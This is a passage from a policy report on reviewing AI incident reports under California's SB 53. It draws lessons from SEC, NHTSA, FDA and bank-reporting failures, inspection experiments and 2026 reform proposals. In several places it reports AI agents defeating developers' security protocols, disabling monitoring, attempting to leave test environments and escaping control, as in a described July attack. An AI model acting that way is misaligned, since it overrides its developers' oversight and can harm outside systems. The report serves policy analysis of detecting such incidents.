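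Section 408 is still much firmer than SB 53's review duty, because it sets a three-year deadline, which a court could easily check, and specifies part of what the reviewer must read. The committee's staff welcomed the rule but thought regular reviews would not be enough. They recommended better methods for choosing risky filings, more staff, and random or targeted audits to look for fraud directly. One bankruptcy cannot show how much SEC reviews achieve in general, but economists have studied that question statistically.

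### The General Motors ignition switch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked at much of the information it received about a deadly defect but did not understand it. In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars, eventually 8.7 million in the United States, because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. That stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths by June 2015.

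Since 2000, federal law has let NHTSA require manufacturers to send it "early warning" data, such as counts of warranty claims and reports of deaths and injuries. NHTSA also collects complaints from drivers. At the request of the Secretary of Transportation, the DOT Office of Inspector General audited how the agency collected and analyzed this information and decided what to investigate. Its 2015 report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, traces what the agency knew about GM's ignition switch from 2003 on. The auditors didn't examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have, so their report isn't enough to divide the blame between the company and the regulator.

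The data were already poor when NHTSA received them. Manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 categories, although a car can have more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA would not advise them on which category to use. In 2005 a GM employee reported that his car had stalled on a highway when his knee touched the key holder. GM filed this under engine cooling. It filed a very similar report in 2007 under electrical problems, and a service bulletin about the same fault under steering. GM indicated that a fatal crash involved none of the listed parts, even though the attached report by a Wisconsin state trooper discussed both the ignition switch and the air bags.

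NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire", though inaccurate categories can also come from honest confusion. The agency had never used its legal authority to inspect manufacturers' records. The director of its defects office said that it relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. NHTSA staff asked the company about inconsistencies, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company itself reported the omission about three years later, in 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles did not send the required data for about ten years, although NHTSA had discovered this in the first year.

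Screening was even weaker. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, about 330 each working day, and a single employee did the first reading of them all. Other duties took up half his time, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day, compared with the two hours allowed for a first reading in the earlier triage example. He set aside about 90% of the complaints. The rest went to eight specialist screeners, and three of those assigned to air bags had no training in them. The staff who interpreted statistical tests of the early-warning data had no training in statistics. They also had no estimate of what the results would look like without a defect, so they couldn't distinguish a real trend from chance.

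NHTSA failed to notice even simple technical problems. Between 2012 and 2013, GM sent it 13 air-bag reports that auditors later thought might involve the ignition switch. NHTSA staff read only one before the recall. Most of the others went unread because GM had started sending documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that the agency's software could not process.

The best opportunity came in 2007. Two NHTSA employees read the file on the Wisconsin crash, which contained the trooper's explanation and data from the car showing that its power was in "accessory" mode, but neither made the connection. In September a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in two GM models, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A senior official wrote that this looked like a case to "jump on". A panel of managers decided against it, partly because they misunderstood when air bags should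 open, and kept no record of their reasons. They asked the screener to keep monitoring the problem, but the screener left the agency in 2008 and nobody took over the monitoring.

There was some evidence for that decision, though it looks indefensible now. An investigator told the panel that drivers of these cars complained about air bags no more often than drivers of similar cars. Complaint counts alone gave NHTSA little reason to single out GM. The important evidence was the explanation in one trooper's report, and recognizing it required someone who knew how the switch, the car's power and the air bags were connected. A regulator of frontier AI will probably face a similar problem, since one well-described incident may reveal more than a count of all incidents.

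The managers also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations they opened in 2011 and 2012 did. The auditors feared that the agency was avoiding serious but uncertain cases, though a high success rate can also mean that an agency chooses its cases well. Screeners learned which proposals managers disliked and stopped making them. NHTSA recorded no justification for 18 of 32 proposals that it turned down in 2013, so the screeners could not learn much from the refusals.

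### What NHTSA fixed

The auditors made 17 recommendations, and NHTSA agreed to carry out all of them by June 2016. In a letter to the Senate that November, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that the agency had completed 12. NHTSA had given manufacturers a template for their reports, reviewed their procedures for collecting data, and let drivers attach photographs and police reports to complaints. When a screener left, a manager now had to reassign that person's cases. If staff had not decided within six weeks whether to investigate a problem, it automatically went onto the agenda of the managers' panel.

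Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the early-warning data. The auditors had asked for a method of telling which statistical results indicated a defect. NHTSA replied that the data could not support such a method. If that was right, manufacturers had spent more than a decade sending figures that could not serve their main purpose, and better staff would not have solved the problem.

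Some of the changes counted as complete had mostly not been put into practice. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) looked at samples of investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021.

| What auditors checked | Target or rule | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage investigations, 2018–2019 sample | 120 days | 617 days on average |
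| First-stage investigations, 2021 sample | 120 days | 296 days on average, with some still open |
| Investigations of all types, 2018–2019 sample | On time | 26 of 27 late |
| Problems under review in September 2021 | A priority score for each | 74 of 182 had none |

NHTSA had also adopted a color code, in which "red" meant a problem that required investigative action and could result in serious injury or death. In 2016 the inspector general closed one recommendation because the agency had adopted criteria for when a problem "must be upgraded to an investigation". In 2023 the auditors found that the procedure didn't require an investigation even for a red problem. They selected the two problems with the highest priority scores in each of the defects office's five vehicle divisions and checked on them more than eight months later. NHTSA was still reviewing five of the ten, including three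 red ones, and had not opened an investigation into any of them.

More staff did not lead to more investigations. NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened about 17 first-stage investigations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 a year from 2015 to 2017. These figures somewhat understate NHTSA's work, because the agency often persuades a manufacturer to recall a car without a formal investigation. In 2019 it opened 88 investigations of all kinds and oversaw 966 recalls. Informal talks carry risks, though. In one case NHTSA decided not to investigate because it believed a manufacturer would act soon. When staff checked four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the discussion, and NHTSA had no clear record of what the two sides had agreed.

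Correction, the last step, also had problems. An audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) found that NHTSA lacked an adequate process for monitoring recalls of passenger vehicles. After persuading a company to fix a defect, an agency still has to check whether the repair works and whether owners get it.

### The examinations of Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The SEC had already read several warnings about him and sent staff to investigate, but they had not uncovered the fraud.

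A team under the SEC's own inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people for *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, including a detailed one in 2005 from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who listed about 30 reasons for suspicion. The agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The inspector general found no evidence of bribery or improper influence, and concluded that none of the five inquiries had been thorough or competent.

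The inquiries relied mostly on Madoff for evidence. He claimed to hold billions of dollars in shares, and the Depository Trust Company, a clearing house, keeps independent records of who owns which shares. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number there and assumed they would expose him within days. The investigators never asked the clearing house for his records. According to the inspector general, those records would have shown less than $18 million of large-company shares on a day in January 2005 when Madoff's client statements showed about $2.5 billion. Examiners on an earlier inquiry had drafted a letter asking another outside body for his trading data, but decided not to send it because the data would take too long to analyze.

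Limited expertise contributed to the SEC's failure to catch Madoff. One team focused on whether he was trading ahead of his clients' orders, partly because its members knew that subject, although the complaint pointed to something much worse. Two SEC offices also examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. California sends its AI incident reports to a cybersecurity center, whose staff might likewise look for the dangers they know best.

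The SEC's failed examinations of Madoff's firm probably made his fraud worse. When investors hesitated, he told them about the examinations, and some were reassured. A superficial review can therefore do more harm than an unread filing, because the company can present it as approval. An AI developer could use a state's review of its incident reports in the same way, particularly if the public could not find out how little the reviewer had checked.

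The SEC's remedies addressed the missing evidence. In December 2009 it tightened its rules to require many investment advisers with control of client assets to undergo surprise inspections by an independent accountant. It also created a central office for tips and trained examiners to confirm assets with third parties. These changes let the SEC check an adviser's claims against records the adviser did not control, without requiring new information in the adviser's own filings.

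### Late medical-device reports

Manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve their product. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, a BMJ study by Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), compared the date manufacturers learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered more than 4.4 million events between September 2019 and December 2022.

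| When the FDA received the report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About one in six of the reports with usable dates was late, and two-thirds of those were more than about five months late. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, so the FDA could deal with much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. Identifying late reports requires no medical expertise, since a computer can compare the dates. The study can't show how many patients the delays harmed, and it can't include events that manufacturers never reported.

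California would have trouble doing the same check. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovered the incident, but the law requires the report to include the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. Without the discovery date, Cal OES could not tell whether a report that arrives three months after an incident is on time or ten weeks late. Cal OES could ask for that date on its form.

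### Banks' suspicious-activity reports

A regulator can also receive far more reports than it can use. American banks must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, about transactions they suspect involve crime. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* counts about 4.6 million of these suspicious-activity reports, or 12,600 a day. Banks have good reason to file too many, because they can face a large fine for failing to report a criminal but no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

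The share of reports that are useful is hard to determine. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had filed about 640,000 reports in a year, and at the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4%. The banks want to file fewer reports, so they have an interest in a low figure. The figure also leaves out some uses, because an investigator can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law-enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 70% said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

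Both results can be true because investigators who already have a suspect get a good deal of help from searching the database for that person's name, even though nobody acts on most reports when they arrive. This works tolerably for money laundering, where an old report may help convict somebody years later, but it would work badly for an AI model that had evaded its developer's controls last week, because that report is useful only if someone reads it in time to intervene.

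In 2020 Congress tried to find out more by requiring the Department of Justice to report every year on how investigators use the banks' data. The same law requires the Treasury to look for ways to simplify filing. In 2022 the GAO was still recommending improvements to the Justice Department's statistics. After half a century of bank reporting, the government could count filings much more easily than it could measure what they achieved. SB 53's annual report could have the same gap, because it need not cover how anyone responded to an incident.

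### How well the comparison with AI holds

We can't learn from these inquiries how often reporting regimes fail, only some of the ways they do, and that would be true even if AI developers were just like banks or carmakers. Enron, GM and Madoff drew inquiries because something had gone badly wrong. Investigators then worked backward and found warnings, which are much easier to recognize once the outcome is known. The Senate doesn't hold inquiries when an honest company's annual report goes unread, or when NHTSA catches a defect early. NHTSA says it has influenced the recall of nearly nine million vehicles a year on average since 2000.

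Some figures are more general. The SEC's 16% review rate covers all annual reports in a year, and the FDA study covers all the device reports that manufacturers filed. But these figures measure how often regulators and companies missed procedural targets, and most late reports and unread filings probably led to no disaster.

The sheer quantity of paper explains a lot of what went wrong, and here the comparison favors AI regulators.

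| Regime | Filings in a year |
|---|---|
| Annual reports to the SEC, fiscal 2001 | 14,600 |
| Complaints to NHTSA, 2014 | Nearly 78,000 |
| Device reports to the FDA, 2019–2022 | About 1.3 million |
| Banks' suspicious-activity reports, fiscal 2023 | About 4.6 million |
| Internal-use summaries, if ten large AI developers filed quarterly | 40 |

If an expert spent a full week on each of those 40 summaries, the work would take 1,600 hours, less than one person's working year. An AI regulator that left its filings unread therefore couldn't cite its workload as an excuse, as the SEC could. The number of filings could grow if lawmakers widened the definition of an incident, but a small team could still review even the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged within some months. Too many reports would become a serious problem only if developers began to send raw logs or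 report every minor malfunction.

AI reports are harder to interpret than financial or car-safety reports. Accountants have agreed standards for recording a sale, and everyone can recognize a car crash, but AI researchers disagree about which behavior in a test indicates a real danger. NHTSA concluded that it could not derive a reliable warning threshold even from its data on millions of cars, and a handful of developers will never produce enough incidents for the statistical methods it attempted. Oversight of AI developers therefore depends more on the judgment of individual readers. The small number of filings makes the reading manageable, but it also means that a single misunderstood report could be the only warning.

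The older regulators had considerable legal powers. The SEC could subpoena Madoff's records, and NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' files. They failed because they did not use those powers, or used them with too little skill. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53, so excellent staff alone would not enable it to make the check that the SEC neglected. The older cases are therefore, if anything, too optimistic a guide to California.

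AI also changes faster than the businesses these regulators dealt with. Enron transformed itself between two reviews three years apart, which was unusual for a company of its size. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in three years. NHTSA's first-stage investigations averaged 617 days in 2018–2019. An investigation of that length that began with one quarterly risk summary would still be open when the sixth summary after it arrived, and the model that caused the concern might no longer be in use. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in hours, while a carmaker has to find millions of owners. A quick review would therefore be more useful for AI than it was for ignition switches, unless the model's weights had already left the developer's control.

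## What experiments measured about disclosure, inspection and publicity

Economists have tried to measure how much difference a better regulator would make by comparing firms that face one extra rule, inspection or news story with similar firms that don't. Inquiries into past disasters can't provide such a measurement. None of the economists' studies concerns AI developers. Some assigned the extra rule, inspection or story at random, which is the most reliable method, while others relied on an accident of law or policy to provide a comparison group.

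### Safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine-safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Companies registered with the SEC must now list their mines' serious safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" at one of their mines, they must also file a notice within four business days.

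The rule made no new information public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration already posted violations on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it could take a lot of work to find out which company ultimately owned a mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used records from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines owned by the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, the covered mines received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection after the rule began. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by 13%.

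Minor citations, which companies don't have to disclose, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on companies by recording serious violations as minor ones once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. Christensen and colleagues also tested whether public anger about the explosion might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. They looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that followed another disaster and applied to every mine, and found that the two groups reacted to it in the same way. These are good checks, though they can't rule out every other difference between public and private owners.

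Coal mines under the rule also produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The drop in productivity is a sign that the mines changed how they worked, not just how they kept records.

Investors probably supplied some of the pressure. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% in the two days after a company filed a danger notice, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the website. A developer without publicly traded shares would face less of this pressure.

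*Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* examines an Ohio program that made facilities put up a sign wherever they discharged pollution into water. Violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8%.

Both results support putting safety information where people will see it. But the mining companies had to repeat what government inspectors had found. The law requires those inspections at least twice a year at surface mines and four times a year at underground mines. An AI developer's transparency report contains the company's own account of its risks. The mining study is therefore better evidence for publishing a regulator's findings than for relying on publication when the regulator has made no findings of its own. It also offers little support for confidential filings, because investors never see them.

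### Press releases about violators

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces each year. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. It didn't announce the cutoff, so companies had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. A company fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, except that it was more likely to appear in the newspaper.

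Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to measure how a press release about one workplace affected its neighbors. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) summarizes the main result as 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

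*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), an earlier draft, explains how he reached the 73%. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. When a company's fine was just above the cutoff, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations, on average, at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release. The 73% is that reduction as a share of the average near companies fined just below the cutoff, which was about 2.4 violations.

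The same division gives an implausible answer for accidents. In the draft, groups of workplaces near a company fined just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalization of at least three workers. That was 47% of the average, so the average was about 0.28. Dividing 0.13 by 0.26 gives 0.5 fewer serious accidents per press release, which is more than the average group had. Press releases may well have prevented accidents, but this estimate is too imprecise to show how many.

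Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, even nearby. Neither did workplaces in areas with weak unions, which suggests that employers worried mainly about what their workers would do with the news. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Publicity might work at least as well on AI developers, because there are only a few of them and news about one reaches all the others. Few AI engineers belong to a union, but many could easily find another job, which may give them leverage similar to that of union members. Anthropic searched its own logs after OpenAI's announcement, which is the kind of response Johnson measured.

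However, OSHA found these violations through its own inspections. A regulator that issued press releases based on incident reports from companies would give companies a reason to stop reporting. The safest way to apply Johnson's finding would be to publicize what inspectors discover, including incidents that companies concealed. California isn't set up for this, because Cal OES has no inspectors under SB 53 and must anonymize its annual report on incidents.

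### Random workplace inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it hadn't picked. All were in industries with high injury rates.

The U.S. Department of Labor reports in its review of the study that injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. Sales, payroll, employment and credit ratings did not detectably change. The department rates the evidence as "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state drew its random sample. They instead built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics, and some of those firms may have been selected for an inspection that never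 took place.

The same researchers later avoided this problem by studying a federal OSHA program that used a lottery to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, which let them compare the workplaces OSHA selected with those it didn't. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, covers 13,251 workplaces. Injuries that caused days off work fell by 3% over about four years at the workplaces OSHA selected, or by 4% at those it actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

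*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher figure for the same program, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period may explain part of the difference. Arnold Ventures also notes that OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which makes the 3% and 4% figures too low. The 9% may be closer to the full effect of inspections, but the 3% is the stricter test of whether they work at all, because the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced it.

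Inspections look cheap even by the lower estimate of injuries prevented. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries according to the foundation, or 2.4 according to Johnson and colleagues. OSHA therefore spent roughly $4,250 or $1,400 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

A trained inspector who could walk around the site and issue fines prevented at most about a tenth of injuries. An official who only reads a company's report would probably prevent fewer, unless the report led to a visit or an order.

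### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The written rules seem strict. Auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. A team can audit no more than 15 plants a year, no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor whose reports are inaccurate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, usually at a price below the cost of taking the required measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

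Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. They changed the system for a randomly chosen half:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool, which was enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
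- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system cut such reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and the pay, not from using more honest auditors.

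Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution levels vary). If the levels followed a bell curve, this drop would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most, though they have some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. The experiment also took place in a state where the regulator often punished violations once it had evidence, so more honest audits might achieve much less where nobody acts on them.

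Before the experiment, the regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use, and its review of them was "mostly pro forma". Factory owners had asked a court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up. A legal duty to read the audits would have made officials spend more time on false numbers.

Illinois' audit rules for AI developers look more like Gujarat's original system than the reformed one, because the developer still hires and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the hope of being hired again seems to have been enough to bias the reports. Having the state assign evaluators, as some have proposed, would remove that incentive, although assignment was only one part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. A well-known firm auditing a famous AI company might have more reputation to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat did.

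### More inspections or better-chosen ones

The same four economists also tested whether a regulator could achieve more by inspecting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), an Indian environmental regulator doubled its inspection rate at a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' working paper of the same title reports gains on the usual administrative measures of success. Plants in the group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit.

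The explanation is that the regulator was already choosing its visits carefully. When it decided for itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits mostly went to plants it had some reason to ignore, where inspectors found minor violations that it was unlikely to punish severely. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

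Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model based on the experiment, that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. If 100 chosen visits cut pollution by 300 tons, adding 100 random visits would cut it by about another 100 tons, so doubling the number of visits would increase the benefit by only a third.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, would prevent the most injuries. Choosing inspections this way could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's program did. The simpler rule of inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. They urge agencies to adopt machine learning for targeting inspections in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory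 Review.

A legal duty to review every filing resembles the extra visits in India, because it makes a regulator spend time on companies it would otherwise have skipped. If the number of staff is fixed, the duty could take them away from the companies that most need attention. It could also encourage officials to count reviews completed and comments sent, which can both rise without making anybody safer.

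The Indian result is a better argument against requiring equally detailed checks of every AI developer than against a duty to review their filings. A handful of developers would produce so few filings that officials could read them all and still have time for detailed checks. Reading everything would also help officials choose which developers to check closely.

Choosing inspection targets well also requires information. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Indian regulator, which targeted its visits fairly well, knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Cal OES has much less experience to draw on, and there are too few developers for it to copy OSHA's machine-learning method. Some random checks would therefore still be useful, since they could uncover problems at a developer that everyone assumed was careful.

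### What happens when the SEC reads a filing

The SEC's reviews of annual reports, which section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made compulsory, closely parallel a duty to review AI filings. When reviewers find something unclear or incomplete, they send the company a comment letter, and the company must explain itself or improve its disclosure. Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) found that more than half of reviews led to a letter in most years, so compulsory review at the SEC is usually more than a formality.

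Letters seem to do some good. Johnston and Petacchi (2017), among others, found that outsiders generally have better information about a company after it receives one. But share prices don't move on average when the letters become public, even though each letter means that a reviewer saw something worth questioning. Most comments may concern small matters, or good news in some letters may cancel out bad news in others.

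The effect of the SEC's letters is hard to isolate because the SEC doesn't send them at random. Companies with low profits, complicated businesses or weak governance are more likely to get one, so these characteristics could explain a difference between companies with and without letters. Companies that hire former SEC employees to handle the correspondence also appear to resist the reviewers' comments more. An AI regulator could face the same resistance, because it would recruit from the small pool of experts that developers also want to hire.

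The bigger limitation is that this research mostly measures what companies write. LawCast's legal guide *Responding to SEC Comments* (2016) explains that SEC reviewers can ask for a clearer account of a deal's risks but don't judge whether the deal is good. A company can satisfy them by describing a risky practice more clearly while continuing it.

A letter from Cal OES about a vague safety framework could have the same result. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a clearer promise would also be easier to enforce, unless the developer responded by promising less.

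### How the effects compare

The table gives the main results, with effects on compliance or reporting separate from effects on actual harm.

| What changed | Compliance or reporting | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety records in mining companies' financial reports | 11% fewer citations per inspection hour | 13% fewer injuries |
| Signs at pollution outfalls in Ohio | About a third fewer violations | About 8% less pollution discharged |
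| OSHA press release about one workplace | 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same sector | Fewer serious accidents, but the size is uncertain |
| Random inspection in California | Not measured | 9.5% fewer injuries |
| Random inspection by federal OSHA | Not measured | 3% to 9% fewer serious injuries |
| New rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors in Gujarat | 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Pollution down by 0.21 standard deviations |
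| Twice as many inspections in India | Slightly better compliance | No clear estimate |

Only the injury figures are similar enough to compare directly, and even those use different definitions of an injury. Repeating safety records in a financial report seems to have reduced injuries by about the same percentage as a random inspection. That doesn't make disclosure a substitute for inspection, because the mines were already inspected several times a year and the disclosures reported what inspectors had found.

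Compliance sometimes improved much more than harm declined. In Ohio, the percentage drop in violations was about four times the percentage drop in pollution. This can happen if many facilities were only slightly over the limit and made small changes to get under it. A review duty for AI could likewise produce a large increase in complete, punctual reports but a much smaller reduction in danger.

Nearly all of these studies depended on something that researchers could measure, such as the number of injuries or the concentration of a chemical in wastewater. AI risk has no settled equivalent. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can measure whether a policy has made them 10% less common. Counts of smaller incidents are a poor substitute, because they also rise when a company looks harder for incidents.

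Mining has a milder version of this problem. Congress acted because of an explosion that killed 29 people, but such disasters are too rare for a study of a few years to detect a change in their frequency, so Christensen and colleagues measured ordinary injuries. A mine can have fewer broken bones and still have a dangerous buildup of gas, which makes the 13% drop in injuries weak evidence that explosions became less likely.

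The Gujarat audit result could be the easiest to reproduce for AI, because part of it required only that two people take the same measurement and compare results. A second evaluator could rerun a random 20% of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model. That would expose an auditor who misreported the results, but it would not show whether the tests measured the right danger.

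## Adding a duty to review and check reports

The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade California to reconsider SB 53 less than nine months after the law took effect. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. CalMatters reports that the order gave Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Newsom wanted outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

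### What California's plan covers

The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license the organizations that verify developers' safety claims. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

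According to the announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could order a shutdown in an emergency. The standards would make reviewing a filing more useful, because a reviewer could compare a developer's conduct with the state's standards and not just the developer's own framework.

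None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Two large developers have been broadly supportive. OpenAI asked in August for an amendment to expand SB 53's safeguards, and Anthropic has welcomed the November report's attention to independent evaluation. But supporting a general aim commits a company to little, and their positions on a 48-hour deadline or state-assigned evaluators will be more informative.

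The governor's headline proposals and Jefferson Public Radio's longer list cover what developers would have to do and what the state could order. Neither includes a duty for Cal OES to answer a report, ask about it or record a conclusion. If lawmakers enacted only the items on those lists, Cal OES would receive many more reports, but its legal duty would still be limited to the single sentence in subdivision (d).

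### Which events to report, and how quickly

The simplest way to widen reporting would be to remove the injury requirement from SB 53's provisions on stolen model weights and loss of control. The November report calls for companies to disclose loss-of-control events like the July attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

Aviation law shows how to write such a rule. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of certain events even if nobody gets hurt, including in-flight fires, mid-air collisions and flight control failures. They don't have to estimate how many people might have died. SB 53's deception clause, by contrast, depends on whether an event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer that doesn't want to report can easily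 decide that the event didn't.

A similar list for AI might include an agent acting on outside computers without permission, a model disabling its monitoring, and anyone copying model weights without authorization. It could also include a user getting substantial help with a weapon before the safeguards intervene.

Near misses are harder to define. An agent that tries a forbidden website and gets blocked has technically attempted to leave its test environment, and a large developer might record such attempts constantly. One solution would be to require an individual report whenever a model gets past a safeguard, and a periodic log of the attempts that safeguards stopped. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed quarterly disclosures, which would suit such a log. The log would also give reviewers a baseline, so if blocked attempts rose from five a quarter to 500,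 an official could ask whether a new model behaves differently or the company has just improved its monitoring.

The 48-hour deadline would help less than it seems to if it still ran from "discovery". OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the July attack on July 21. If it also discovered the attack that day, its report would have been due on July 23, two days after the public announcement. A deadline that runs from reasonable belief, like New York's, might have started running in May, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity, if the law had also covered loss of control without injury.

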